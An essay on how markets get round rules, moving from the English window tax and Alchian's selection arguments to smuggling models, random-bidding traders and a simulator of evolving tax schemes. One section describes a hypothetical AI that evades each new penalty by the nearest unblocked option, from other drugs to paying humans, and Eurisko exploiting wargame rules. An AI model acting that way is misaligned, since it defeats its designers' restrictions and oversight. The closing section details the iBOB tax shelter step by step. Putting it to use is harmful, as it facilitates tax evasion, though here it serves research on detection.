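# Market circumvention of rules and the intentions of the people who carry it out

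## What it means to call a market's evasion of a rule mindless

The window tax was an annual tax on houses in England, and later Scotland, from 1696 to 1851. Parliament based the charge on the number of windows, which assessors could count from the street and which roughly indicated the occupants' wealth. Householders responded by having fewer windows. Economists use the episode to teach how taxes distort choices. It is also a well-recorded case of market circumvention, in which a rule blocks or burdens an activity and the market shifts to a close substitute that the rule does not reach. People bricked up windows to save tax, yet some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite market circumvention as goal-like behaviour with no mind behind it. "Mindless" can mean several things, and whether it fits this case depends on which is meant.

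### The window tax

Under the schedule that began in 1747, households with nine windows or fewer paid no window tax. Those with 10 to 14 windows paid 6 pence a year on every window, those with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and those with 20 or more paid a shilling (12 pence). The tenth window therefore cost a household 60 pence a year rather than 6, because it made the other nine taxable too. Average income at the time was a little under £20 a year.

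For *The Window Tax*, the economists Oates and Schwab (2015) gathered local tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in Ludlow, a market town in Shropshire. If the tax was changing people's choices, unusually many houses should have had 9, 14 or 19 windows, the numbers just below the tax thresholds. The table shows the share of houses near each threshold and the tax due under the schedule.

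| Windows | Window tax per year | Share of houses (Oates and Schwab) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 4.2% |
| 9 | none | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5s | 4.2% |
| 13 | 6s 6d | 6.0% |
| 14 | 7s | 17.7% |
| 15 | 11s 3d | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13s 6d | 3.4% |
| 19 | 14s 3d | 6.5% |
| 20 | 20s | 1.0% |

Some 43 per cent of the houses had exactly one window fewer than a tax threshold. When Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows in 1761, the spike at nine windows moved to seven. In a second sample, of 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire between 1761 and 1765, 27.4 per cent had seven windows and only 2.9 per cent had eight, whereas just 3.0 per cent of the earlier sample had seven. The samples come from different counties, so they do not compare the same houses before and after the change. Regional taste might explain the spike in one sample, but it is unlikely to have matched the tax schedule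 in both.

The records show only the windows that assessors counted. Oates and Schwab began their sample in 1747 because an act of that year made the counts more trustworthy by fining householders 20 shillings for each blocked window they reopened without notice. The counts were still imperfect, since Glantz (2008) reports in *A Tax on Light and Air* that within a year of the act people were stopping up windows again and local commissioners were obstructing the surveyors. Some of Ludlow's nine-window houses may have had a tenth window behind boards.

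Counts of windows show what people chose but not why. In *The Window Tax*, an earlier summary of their research, Oates and Schwab (2014) inferred from the spikes that people chose their number of windows to avoid tax. Glantz's history supplies more direct evidence. In 1747 the tax commissioners complained that householders put a few sacks of corn in a living room and called it a granary, which was exempt, or covered a window with mud and cow dung that washed off in the next rain. A century later the president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that people in nearly every house on one Soho street had hired him to reduce their number of windows.

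Together, these decisions made the country darker and less healthy. Oates and Schwab estimate, from a rough simulation fitted to their data, that the tax reduced the average number of windows in a house from 16.2 to 14.1. In Edinburgh, builders put up a whole row of houses with no windows on the bedroom floor, and doctors blamed the lack of air for typhus and dysentery. The householders meant to save tax, not to darken the country, and many resented the dark. The day after the prime minister, William Pitt, tripled the rates in 1797, people blocked up thousands of windows and chalked on them "Lighten our darkness we beseech thee, O Pitt!"

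### Circumvention, agents and intentions

*Circumvention* here means getting what a rule's makers meant to prevent, by a route that the rule does not cover or does not catch, whether or not the route is lawful. Parliament meant the window tax to fall on property and used windows only as a measure of it, so a prosperous family in a valuable house with nine windows escaped a tax that Parliament wanted it to pay. A builder who designed the house with nine windows and a householder who boarded up the tenth and later reopened it in secret both circumvented the tax, though only the householder broke the law.

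This definition leaves out intention, which some laws against circumvention require and others don't. The European Union imposes anti-dumping duties on imports that a foreign producer sells too cheaply. *Article 13 Circumvention* defines circumvention of these duties as a change in the pattern of trade that stems from a practice with no sufficient economic justification apart from the duty. An official can apply that test to shipments and costs without establishing what any exporter intended. Under a British sanctions law, *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, the offender must take part intentionally, knowing that the object or effect of the activity is to circumvent a prohibition.

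An *agent* is something that has aims and beliefs and acts on them. This is close to the standard conception in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as the capacity to act intentionally. In a much looser sense, anything that causes a change is an agent, even acid, and nobody would dispute that markets are agents in that sense. A *planner* is an agent that represents an overall outcome and acts to bring it about. Someone can be a planner for one outcome and not for another. A householder who bricks up his window is a planner for his own front wall, but he would be a planner for the nation's windows only if he pictured a country with fewer windows and bricked up his own to help bring it about.

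An *intention* is an aim that guides what someone does, and a single act can be intentional under one description but not under another. In the encyclopedia's example, a person turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she did not know was there. She turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally. Similarly, a householder who blocked a window saved tax intentionally and made the country a little darker without intending to. An *intention to evade* is a participant's aim of getting round a particular rule. It differs from the aim that the whole market should get round the rule, which hardly any householder can have had.

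A person may foresee a result and go ahead without aiming at it, which is a middle case between intent and ignorance. Mondaq's *Council Regulation 833/2014 broadening the scope of EU sanctions* describes a change to the European Union's rules on Russia that extends the ban on circumvention to people who do not seek it but know that their activity may have that effect and accept this. A landlord who blocked the windows of a tenement could see that his tenants would live in the dark, and he accepted that.

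### Selection and variation

A market can also change without anyone designing the change. In *selection*, some strategies become more common than others because they survive more often or people copy them more. *Variation* is the supply of different strategies that selection acts on, whether they arise by chance or by design. Both terms come from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass their advantage on to their offspring. None of the three involves purpose. The requirements are even looser for human practices. According to the encyclopedia's *Cultural Evolution* (2007), tools can evolve by selection so long as there are different types, newer tools somewhat resemble older ones, and the types that suit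 local demands tend to become more common.

A town could end up with a spike in nine-window houses without any builder trying to beat the tax. Its builders, who have never read the tax schedule, might put up houses with anything from seven to twelve windows. Tenants would find the nine-window houses cheap to live in for their size, so those would let first, and over some years builders would copy whatever let fastest. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that much of what looks like calculation by firms could arise in a similar way. Nobody could use the Ludlow counts alone to distinguish this town from one in which every builder had studied the act. That would take evidence of the kind Glantz collected, about what people said and did to the assessors.

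People in the imagined town still use their minds. Tenants compare costs and builders decide what to copy, while genes do neither. Some critics of cultural evolution conclude that, when people make such choices, selection explains little that an ordinary history of those choices would not.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a pattern much like the one in Ludlow, as a problem for the designers of AI systems. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site to which he contributed, he considers what happens when designers try to make a system safe by forbidding its bad behaviours one at a time. Suppose the system gives every option x a score U(x) and picks the option with the highest score. The designers dislike the option it picks. They add a penalty P(x), which is large for the options they mean to forbid and zero for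 the rest, so that the system now picks the x with the highest value of

U(x) − P(x).

The new choice is often the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the option most like the forbidden one that still serves the same end and falls outside the designers' definition of what they forbade. A later LessWrong post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, explains why. The system picked the forbidden option because it scored well, so similar options probably score well too. This is only a tendency. If everything near the forbidden option scores badly, the search will end somewhere else, and Yudkowsky attaches conditions to the claim, including that the range of options is too rich for anyone to list.

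His own illustration is an imaginary AI system whose goal is human happiness. When it plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for heroin. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, then to paying humans to administer the heroin. Each penalty works until the system can think of more options.

A comment beneath the LessWrong post describes a real case from a naval wargame that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played in the early 1980s. Eurisko's fleet exploited a rule that let damaged ships trade places with fresh ones in the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow this exchange, which made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

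The window tax fits the formula closely. Let x be the number of windows, U(x) the yearly value to the household of a house with x windows, after the cost of the windows, and P(x) the tax. Suppose a household would choose eleven windows if there were no tax, and that the tenth is worth 20 pence a year to it and the eleventh 10 pence. These two values are invented, but the tax rates are those of 1747. With eleven windows, the household owes 66 pence. With ten, it owes 60 pence and loses light worth 10 pence. With nine, it owes nothing and loses light worth 30 pence, so nine is the new best choice. Seven or eight windows would also be free of tax, but the household would lose more light and save no further tax.

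A household that wanted many more windows might do better to pay the tax. Oates and Schwab give the general rule for a tax with one threshold: a household pays when the value it places on the extra windows above the threshold, minus the tax on them, exceeds the tax on all the windows below. Real householders followed such rules only roughly. No household in the simulation chose ten windows, but 4.2 per cent of the actual houses had ten.

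Parliament, like Yudkowsky's programmers, kept adding to the rule. When surveyors began to tax workrooms inside the house, people built separate outhouses for their trades, and the act of 1747 then extended the tax to kitchens, sculleries, brewhouses and similar rooms whether or not they adjoined the house. When Parliament extended the tax to seven-window houses in 1766, Glantz records, the number of houses with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds. The English case differs in one large way from the imaginary AI system, which has a single U and conducts a single search. In England many thousands of households searched, each with its own U, and nobody computed a score for the country as a whole.

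### Four senses of "mindless"

The argument at stake takes three sentences. Markets get round prohibitions. Markets have no mind. Therefore getting round prohibitions does not require a mind.

If the argument is sound, an AI system could slip past its restrictions in the same persistent way without having anything that deserves the name of an aim. But "no mind" can stand for at least four different claims about a market:

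1. No mind directs the whole.
2. No participant aims at the overall result.
3. No participant aims to get round the rule.
4. The participants' aims make no difference to the result.

A market may be mindless in one of these senses and not in another. Nobody directed the householders of Ludlow, and none of them wanted a darker country, but many wanted to get round the tax. In the imagined town of ignorant builders, not even the builders wanted to get round it. Someone who bricked up his windows to help make England darker would have aimed at the overall result without directing anyone.

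The fourth claim is about causes, while the other three concern who directs the market or what its participants have in mind. Suppose that every builder in a town studies the act and designs his houses to beat it, but that tenants' preferences and copying would have produced the same spike at nine windows within a few years. The builders intend to evade the act, but their intentions make no difference to how many windows the houses end up with. Now suppose instead that copying alone would have taken fifty years, or would have stopped at eight windows, or would have failed each time Parliament amended the act. Then the builders' intentions matter a great deal, though a count of windows on a single date might be the same in both towns. Settling the fourth claim therefore requires knowing what the market would have done if the people in it had wanted something else.

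## How selection alone can move a market round a prohibition

In the 1940s economists argued over whether businessmen make the cost calculations that textbooks attribute to them. Richard Lester held that they don't and that the textbook theory was therefore wrong, while Fritz Machlup disagreed on both points. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, quotes Armen Alchian as calling both positions irrelevant. In Alchian's view, firms that happen to do the profitable thing stay in business and the others fail, whatever their owners were thinking. The *selection-based account* of circumvention applies this idea to prohibitions. It holds that differences in survival, together with copying, explain how a market gets round a rule, whatever the participants have in mind.

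### Profit as the test of survival

Alchian's argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) begins with uncertainty. A businessman cannot simply choose the most profitable action, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. Suppose one venture has a higher average return but might lose a great deal, while another has a lower average and a narrower spread. Alchian says it makes no sense to ask which of the two is "the maximum", so "maximise profits" cannot be the rule that firms follow.

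Afterwards, though, anyone can see from a firm's accounts whether it made money. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they lose money. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", because a firm does not need the largest possible profit to survive. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

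Alchian applied the point to wages. Wages could rise and every businessman could truthfully tell a researcher that he had not changed the size of his workforce. But firms that already used little labour for their capital would now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them would survive. Some years later the average firm would use less labour, as Alchian predicted, because the mix of firms had changed even though no firm had changed its methods.

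Suppose a government puts a heavy duty on steel from one country, and a few importers have always bought that steel through a neighbouring country that the duty does not cover. The other importers lose money and close. Trade statistics will then show steel arriving mainly through the neighbour, which looks like evasion, though the surviving importers are buying exactly as they did before.

### The travellers from Chicago

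To isolate the effect of selection, Alchian assumed that no one reasons or has foresight. Plants grow toward the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster, though the plants seem to be seeking the sun. He wrote that such survivors may appear to have adapted to their environment when the environment has "adopted" them.

His main example concerns thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out, so all the moving traffic is on the road with petrol. Those drivers were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, while those on the first road run out. The pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed his route.

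If a ban replaces the moved petrol, the example becomes a simple model of circumvention, in which traffic dies out on the road the authorities close and continues on one they left open. Two features of the example make the market look more capable than it is. First, stranded drivers wait in their cars until petrol arrives, whereas most bankrupt firms and imprisoned smugglers do not resume business when conditions improve. Second, no extra drivers join the road that has petrol, which carries all the traffic only because traffic has stopped everywhere else. The example explains where the remaining trade is found, but not how a banned trade could keep up its volume.

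### Luck among the survivors

Long survival can be due to luck rather than skill. Alchian illustrated this with a thought experiment from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs will remain after a thousand years. The number of pairs falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time, so a game a hundred times longer still leaves about a tenth as many.

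A firm that has lasted a century may have survived entirely by chance. Alchian held that nobody can infer anything from its age without knowing how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their ventures were. The same caution applies to a smuggler with a long record. If 10,000 smugglers each face a one-in-ten chance of arrest on every run, about 50 of them will complete 50 runs even if none has any skill. If a journalist interviewed those 50, they would still attribute much of their success to their methods.

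Some who build on Alchian's article have been less careful. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as excessive bureaucracy, may restrain the biases of the people in them, and they treat the persistence of these features as strong evidence for this. But features can also persist through luck, as Borel's coin-tossers did. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, described in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, selection can even work against the most skilled firms. Each firm's results depend on its skill and on luck that carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, so very good results come increasingly from luck as time passes.

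### Sufficient but not necessary

Alchian concluded that "individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary", but added that he was not claiming they were absent. Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's collected papers, goes further. In his introduction to *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (2006), he credits Alchian with making clear that only how people behave matters, not how they think. Alchian claimed less in the article, where he allowed that foresight can affect the outcome.

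In the second half of the article, Alchian reintroduced purposeful behavior, starting with imitation. When people cannot tell which action will pay, they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He thought many business habits, such as the customary mark-up on a price, began as imitations of successful firms. Copying can also produce new methods by accident. A firm that imitates its rival badly may acquire a feature nobody planned, and if the firm prospers, others will copy that feature.

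His other addition was trial and error, though he doubted that it could take a firm to the best option. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can reach the top of one rock by always moving upwards, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound. (The philosopher Jon Elster regards the ability to accept a loss now for a larger gain later as a mark of intentional choice.) Trial and error is even harder in a changing environment, because a firm can no longer compare this year's result with last year's. A smuggler who switches routes in the month when the police reorganise their patrols learns little from getting through.

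### Consumers without preferences

Becker extended Alchian's approach to households in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, a Spanish version of an article he published in English in 1962. To explain why people buy less of a good when its price rises, economists had long assumed that each household picks the bundle of goods it likes best. Becker showed that budget limits can produce the same response in a large market even if households have no consistent preferences.

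In an invented example, each household has £12 to spend on gin at £2 a bottle and beer at £1. It spends the whole sum but splits it at random between the two, with every split equally likely. Across thousands of households, half the money goes on each drink, so the average household buys 3 bottles of gin and 6 of beer. A tax then raises the price of gin to £4. To separate the change in relative prices from the loss of income, Becker gives households enough extra money to afford the old average bundle, which here brings their total to £18. They still split their money at random, so the average household spends £9 on each drink and buys 2¼ bottles of gin and 9 of beer. Gin sales fall by a quarter and beer sales rise by half, although nobody is trying to avoid the tax.

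Becker also considered households at the opposite extreme, which keep buying what they bought before whenever they can. A household that used to buy 2 bottles of gin and 8 of beer can still afford them with its £18. One that bought 5 bottles of gin and 2 of beer would now need £22, so it has to buy something else. Every household forced to change drank more gin than average, so total purchases of gin will tend to fall. Becker concluded that the fall in demand that economists observe when a price rises is equally consistent with rational and irrational households. For the same reason, a count of windows in Ludlow is weak evidence of what householders intended.

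No household in this model dies out or copies another, so strictly speaking the model does not involve selection. Becker linked it to selection through limits on resources, since a firm cannot make losses forever, just as a household cannot forever spend more than it has. He thought Alchian's argument had established only this, and that it was easy to find counterexamples to the stronger claim that surviving firms must act as if they maximised profit.

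The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not eliminated rationality. According to Langlois's *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (2009), Kirzner pointed out that Becker's consumers take prices as given. Liberty Matters' *The Centrality of Human Purposiveness* (2017) makes the wider argument that prices adjust because people trying to improve their position discover opportunities and learn from them. Kirzner's reply matters more for a black market, where traders have to find out what a scarce good will now fetch, than for a tax, where the government imposes much of the price change itself. Economists later tested how much intelligence traders need to find prices by replacing them with programs that bid at random.

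Becker's households also choose only among goods already on sale. If the shops stock no beer, random spending will not brew any.

### Three smuggling routes

Alchian's travellers and Becker's households each show part of what a market needs to get round a ban, and a small calculation shows the rest. Suppose 10,000 smugglers carry equal loads and never change route. Ninety per cent use route A, 8 per cent use B and 2 per cent use C. In every round the police catch half of those on A, none of those on B and a tenth of those on C.

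| Round | A | B | C | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,000 | 800 | 200 | 10,000 | 8.0% |
| 1 | 4,500 | 800 | 180 | 5,480 | 14.6% |
| 2 | 2,250 | 800 | 162 | 3,212 | 24.9% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 800 | 146 | 2,071 | 38.6% |
| 4 | 563 | 800 | 131 | 1,494 | 53.6% |

The shares follow a simple rule:

new share = old share × the route's survival rate ÷ the average survival rate.

In the first round 54.8 per cent of all smugglers survive, so B's share rises from 8 per cent to 8 ÷ 0.548, or 14.6 per cent. After four rounds B carries about 54 per cent of the remaining traffic, though it has the same 800 smugglers as at the start. Total traffic has fallen to about 15 per cent of the original, so the police have nearly succeeded. Anyone who saw only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the trade had moved from A to B.

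Each smuggler carries a fixed load, so only newcomers can restore the volume. Suppose that after each round enough people enter the trade to bring the number back to 10,000, and each picks a surviving smuggler at random and takes up his route. The percentages are the same as in the table, but they are now percentages of 10,000, so after four rounds B has about 5,360 smugglers instead of 800. The newcomers don't need to know why anyone survived. Those who failed are in prison and nobody can copy them, so even copying at random favours the safer routes.

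Other ways of copying give different results. If all newcomers join the route with the fewest arrests, B has 93 per cent of the trade after four rounds. If they all join the busiest route, A still has 91 per cent after four rounds, despite losing half its smugglers every time, because newcomers keep replacing them. Copying moves a market round a ban only if newcomers choose routes by the success, or at least the survival, of the smugglers using them, rather than by popularity.

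If there were a fourth route, D, on which the police would catch nobody but which no one had ever tried, its share would stay at zero in every round, because the rule above multiplies each route's share by its survival rate. But if one newcomer in a hundred takes D by mistake while the rest copy survivors at random, D has about 3 per cent of the trade after four rounds and is growing. Alchian allowed for this near the end of his article, where he wrote that how common a practice becomes depends both on its chance of success once somebody tries it and on the chance that somebody tries it at all. He saw no reason to assume that the most promising actions are also the most likely to be tried.

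Selection therefore needs a supply of variation and a means of copying, and the kind of variation limits what it can produce. In *Natural and Economic Selection*, Schwesinger (2013) criticises economists for assuming that selection will produce whatever works best. He draws on developmental biology, which has found that animals as different as flies and mice use very similar genes to lay out the body from front to back. Mutation mostly rearranges inherited body plans, so natural selection acts on only a narrow set of alternatives.

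A smuggler who makes a mistake while copying someone else's route will still end up somewhere near it. Chance variation like this could lead a market to something like the nearest unblocked strategy without anybody looking for it, since people tend to stumble into options close to existing practice. For the same reason, it is a poor way to reach distant options. A scheme that needs a shell company, a friendly bank and a forged certificate of origin earns nothing until all three are in place, and very few people will assemble such a scheme by mistake.

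### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose, who had studied under Machlup at Johns Hopkins University, attacked Alchian's article in 1952. She objected that biological analogies explain events without reference to the "conscious willed decisions of human beings" (quoted in Liberty Matters). An analogy can explain something only if the two cases have enough in common, and in her view animals and firms do not. People run firms to make money, and any theory of the firm has to include that motive.

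Alchian answered the complaint about biology in 1953, writing that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He had added the analogy because readers of an early draft thought it would help. His answer is a good one, because the examples of the Chicago drivers and the Paris coin-tossers don't depend on genes, and neither does the arithmetic of the smuggling routes. Levallois finds the deeper model for Alchian's argument in statistical physics, which derives the steady pressure of a gas from the erratic movements of its molecules.

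The answer is weaker against the rest of Penrose's objection. If Alchian is claiming only that a market could shift without foresight, pointing out that real businessmen have foresight does not refute him, and he had already granted that they do. But explaining an actual case of circumvention requires saying where the new routes came from and why newcomers copied the right people. In most real markets, the explanation will include people who were looking for a way round the rule. Liberty Matters reads Penrose as arguing that somebody has to discover a profitable strategy before a market can select it. That discovery need not be deliberate, since mistakes like that of the smuggler who strays onto route D can also supply new strategies, but her objection still holds as a claim about how such strategies usually arise.

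Her second argument, summarised by Gojon (2023), was that if economists can tell which firms will survive, they must know how to make a profit, and then businessmen could know it too. Alchian rightly replied that knowing the conditions for survival is not the same as knowing how to meet them in a particular case. A customs chief can be sure that smugglers will do best on unwatched roads without knowing which roads those are. This limits what the theory can predict, though. The chief can expect trade to turn up somewhere his officers are not, but he cannot tell from the theory where to send them.

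Penrose also worried about the moral effect of such explanations. She wrote that attributing the growth of firms to laws of nature surrounds it with an "aura of 'naturalness'" and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, connects this with her dislike of social Darwinism, the use of evolutionary ideas to defend unrestrained business, and notes that she cited John D. Rockefeller's description of a large company's growth as the survival of the fittest. An official who believes that markets get round bans by a natural process may likewise stop asking who is carrying out the evasion. That is a reason to be careful with the selection-based account, but it doesn't affect whether the account is true.

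Late in life, Penrose praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

### Keeping what works

A more damaging criticism is that the comparison with evolution, even if accepted, is incomplete. Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, but he did not say what makes a firm keep doing whatever made it successful. Penrose had noticed this gap, and Sidney Winter pressed the point in the 1960s.

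In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits, because firms that do so, even by habit or chance, will prosper and the others will lose resources. This was a bolder claim than Alchian's, which was only that selection favours firms that do better than their rivals. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, challenged Friedman's claim by asking under what conditions selection would favour firms that maximise. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, later took the question further. One condition is that a firm must keep a successful policy long enough for selection to act on it. If a firm finds the best policy this year and drops it next year, its profits come from a policy it no longer follows. Other firms must also be able to copy the policy if it is to spread beyond the firm that found it.

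The smuggling example assumed this by fixing each smuggler on one route. Suppose instead that survivors choose afresh before every round, each with a 90 per cent chance of taking A, 8 per cent of taking B and 2 per cent of taking C. Just after the arrests, B's share of the survivors is 14.6 per cent, as before, but it drops back to 8 per cent when they choose again. The same happens in every later round, so B's gains do not accumulate. After four rounds only 9 per cent of the smugglers remain, compared with 15 per cent when they kept to their routes.

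Winter's objection therefore succeeds against Alchian's model of pure chance. It is weaker against the second half of the article, where firms imitate one another and turn the results into conventions, because a convention keeps a practice going. Alchian had most of the ideas he needed for an answer but did not put them together. Winter later did so with Richard Nelson in a 1982 book, which Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe as applying the ideas of variation, replication and selection to firms. Nelson and Winter gave the role of genes to routines, a firm's settled ways of doing things.

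Retention is a handicap when the rule or its enforcement changes. The literature on organisations calls this the "competency trap", in which a firm is stuck with skills that suited earlier conditions. Suppose that newcomers have been copying survivors at random for four rounds, so that 54 per cent of smugglers are on B and 38 per cent on A. The police now leave A alone and start catching half of those on B. After one more round of copying, A has 52 per cent of the trade. The market could return to its old route this quickly only because more than a third of the smugglers had never left it. If the police had cleared A completely, newcomers would have had nobody there to copy, and someone would have had to remember the route or think of it again.

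## What happens when programs replace the people

In a simulation, researchers can replace people with programs and set exactly what goals, information and memory each program has. This lets them test whether a market would still get round a ban without human intentions, which they cannot remove from real smugglers. Four groups of experiments do this, starting with bidders that pick prices at random and ending with sellers that learn from millions of rounds of trading. The conclusions they support about circumvention depend on how much the researchers built in, and in particular on where the programs got their goals.

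### Bidders that choose at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computerised trading, the economist Shyam Sunder designed a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. As Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, his students first traded by hand in a double auction, a market in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. The six buyers each knew only what a unit was worth to them, and the six sellers only what it cost them. Theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too.

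The program that Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote had one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and did not learn or look for the best price. They only avoided offers that would lose them money. A market of twelve such programs still captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

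A small example from their later work shows how. A seller can produce a good for $7, and it is worth $19 to one buyer and $13 to another. Selling to the first buyer creates a gain of $12 and selling to the second only $6, so the second sale is 50 per cent efficient. If both buyers bid at random up to their values, the first will bid higher about two times in three, and the higher bid gets priority. Sunder calculates that handing out goods at random can push efficiency almost to zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest raises the worst expected result to 75 per cent, and letting sellers name prices too raises it to 81 per cent.

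Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a "budget constraint" and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market could impose it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, he would have to interrogate her about its value and confiscate any extra cash. The constraint is a property of the bidder that economists call individual rationality, meaning that she accepts only trades that leave her no worse off. Much of the market's efficiency depends on it, because random bidders without it do not reach an efficient result. Tubaro, in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, similarly finds that the programs always act to improve their position, though they do not maximise anything.

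Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random bidders' prices converge. In a typical trading period, those prices had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. The standard deviation was 1.74 for a program that estimated from past trades which offers would succeed and then chose the most profitable.

The critics are right on both points, and Sunder now describes the ban on losses as a weak form of individual rationality, though he thinks it almost indistinguishable from the limits that markets impose. So Gode and Sunder did give the programs an aim, though a very small one, which was to avoid losses. It is still striking that this is enough for goods to end up in nearly the right hands.

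This experiment concerns who gets the goods, and it included no prohibition to evade. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) came closer by adding a price ceiling slightly above the price that would balance supply and demand. Such ceilings had lowered human traders' prices in laboratory markets of the early 1980s, although in theory they should make no difference. Economists supposed that the traders had changed their strategies, with sellers opening at lower prices and buyers responding with lower bids.

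The random bidders could not change their strategies, so they kept naming prices above the ceiling, and the market rejected those offers. With a ceiling of 47, the average price still fell from 46.5 to 45.01. In the simplest case, where a seller's cost is 0 and a buyer's value is 1, random offers produce an average price of 0.50. If the market rejects every offer above 0.60, the average drops to 0.30, because only the lower offers can result in a trade. The programs reproduced five of the seven effects that experimenters had found with people. One of the two they missed was a brief jump in prices after the ceiling was lifted, which requires traders who remember the ceiling.

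A market can therefore appear to react to a rule when no trader in it has reacted. But this reaction is compliance, since the software enforces the ceiling perfectly and the programs trade a single uniform good, so they cannot take under-the-counter payments or sell a worse product at the legal price. *Price Controls, Non-Price Quality Competition, and the Nonexistence of Competitive Equilibrium* describes experiments on markets with goods of several qualities, where traders who cannot compete on price can compete on quality. Gode and Sunder's programs could not vary quality, so their experiment could not show whether programs bidding at random would get around a ceiling that way.

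### Tax schemes that evolve

American tax advisers have long sold shelters in which each step appears to obey the law but the steps together avoid the tax. When auditors learned to detect one called BOSS, a variant known as Son of BOSS escaped them. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes STEALTH, a simulator built to anticipate such variants. In it, a population of tax schemes and a population of audit rules evolve against each other.

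They tested it on a known scheme, Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis, or iBOB. The scheme exploits an asset's *basis*, the figure, usually the purchase price, that the owner subtracts from the sale price to work out the taxable gain. Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms*, an earlier paper from the same project, explain it with a taxpayer called Mr Jones. He owns 99 per cent of a partnership, JonesCo, which owns 99 per cent of another, NewCo. NewCo owns a hotel with a basis of $120 that is now worth $200. If NewCo simply sold the hotel to a Mr Brown, Jones's side would receive $198, subtract its $119 share of the basis, and owe tax on a gain of $79. Instead, Jones does the following:

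1. JonesCo sells its share of NewCo to FamilyTrust, which Jones also controls, in return for a promissory note for $198.
2. NewCo uses an option in the tax code, a Section 754 election, to raise FamilyTrust's share of the hotel's basis to $198. The option exists so that an outsider who pays full price for a share of a partnership does not owe tax on gains from before he bought it.
3. FamilyTrust never pays the note. JonesCo has received no money, so it reports no gain, and it doesn't sue because Jones controls both sides.
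4. NewCo sells the hotel to Brown. FamilyTrust's share of the price is $198 and its share of the basis is $198, so the taxable gain is zero.

STEALTH searches for such schemes with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. Each scheme starts as a random list of whole numbers. A set of rewriting rules, called a grammar, turns the numbers into transactions, for example that NewCo gives Brown the hotel for $200 in cash. The simulator carries out the transactions under a simplified tax code and scores the result:

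fitness = deductible loss × (1 − audit score).

A scheme's fitness is its tax advantage multiplied by one minus its audit score. The audit score is the sum of the points that an audit sheet assigns to the suspicious events in the scheme. The points on a sheet must total one, because auditors cannot watch everything. If a scheme has a tax advantage of $79 and contains one event that carries 0.3 points, its fitness is 79 × 0.7, or 55.3. Schemes with higher fitness leave more copies, some with random changes and some with segments swapped from other schemes. Audit sheets evolve in the same way, but a sheet's fitness is the negative of the scheme's fitness.

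Warner and colleagues justify a score of this form by the taxpayer's expected return. If a scheme saves G in tax, auditors detect it with probability p, and the penalty is φ times the saving, the scheme is worth G(1 − pφ) on average. If the penalty is twice the saving, the scheme loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds one half.

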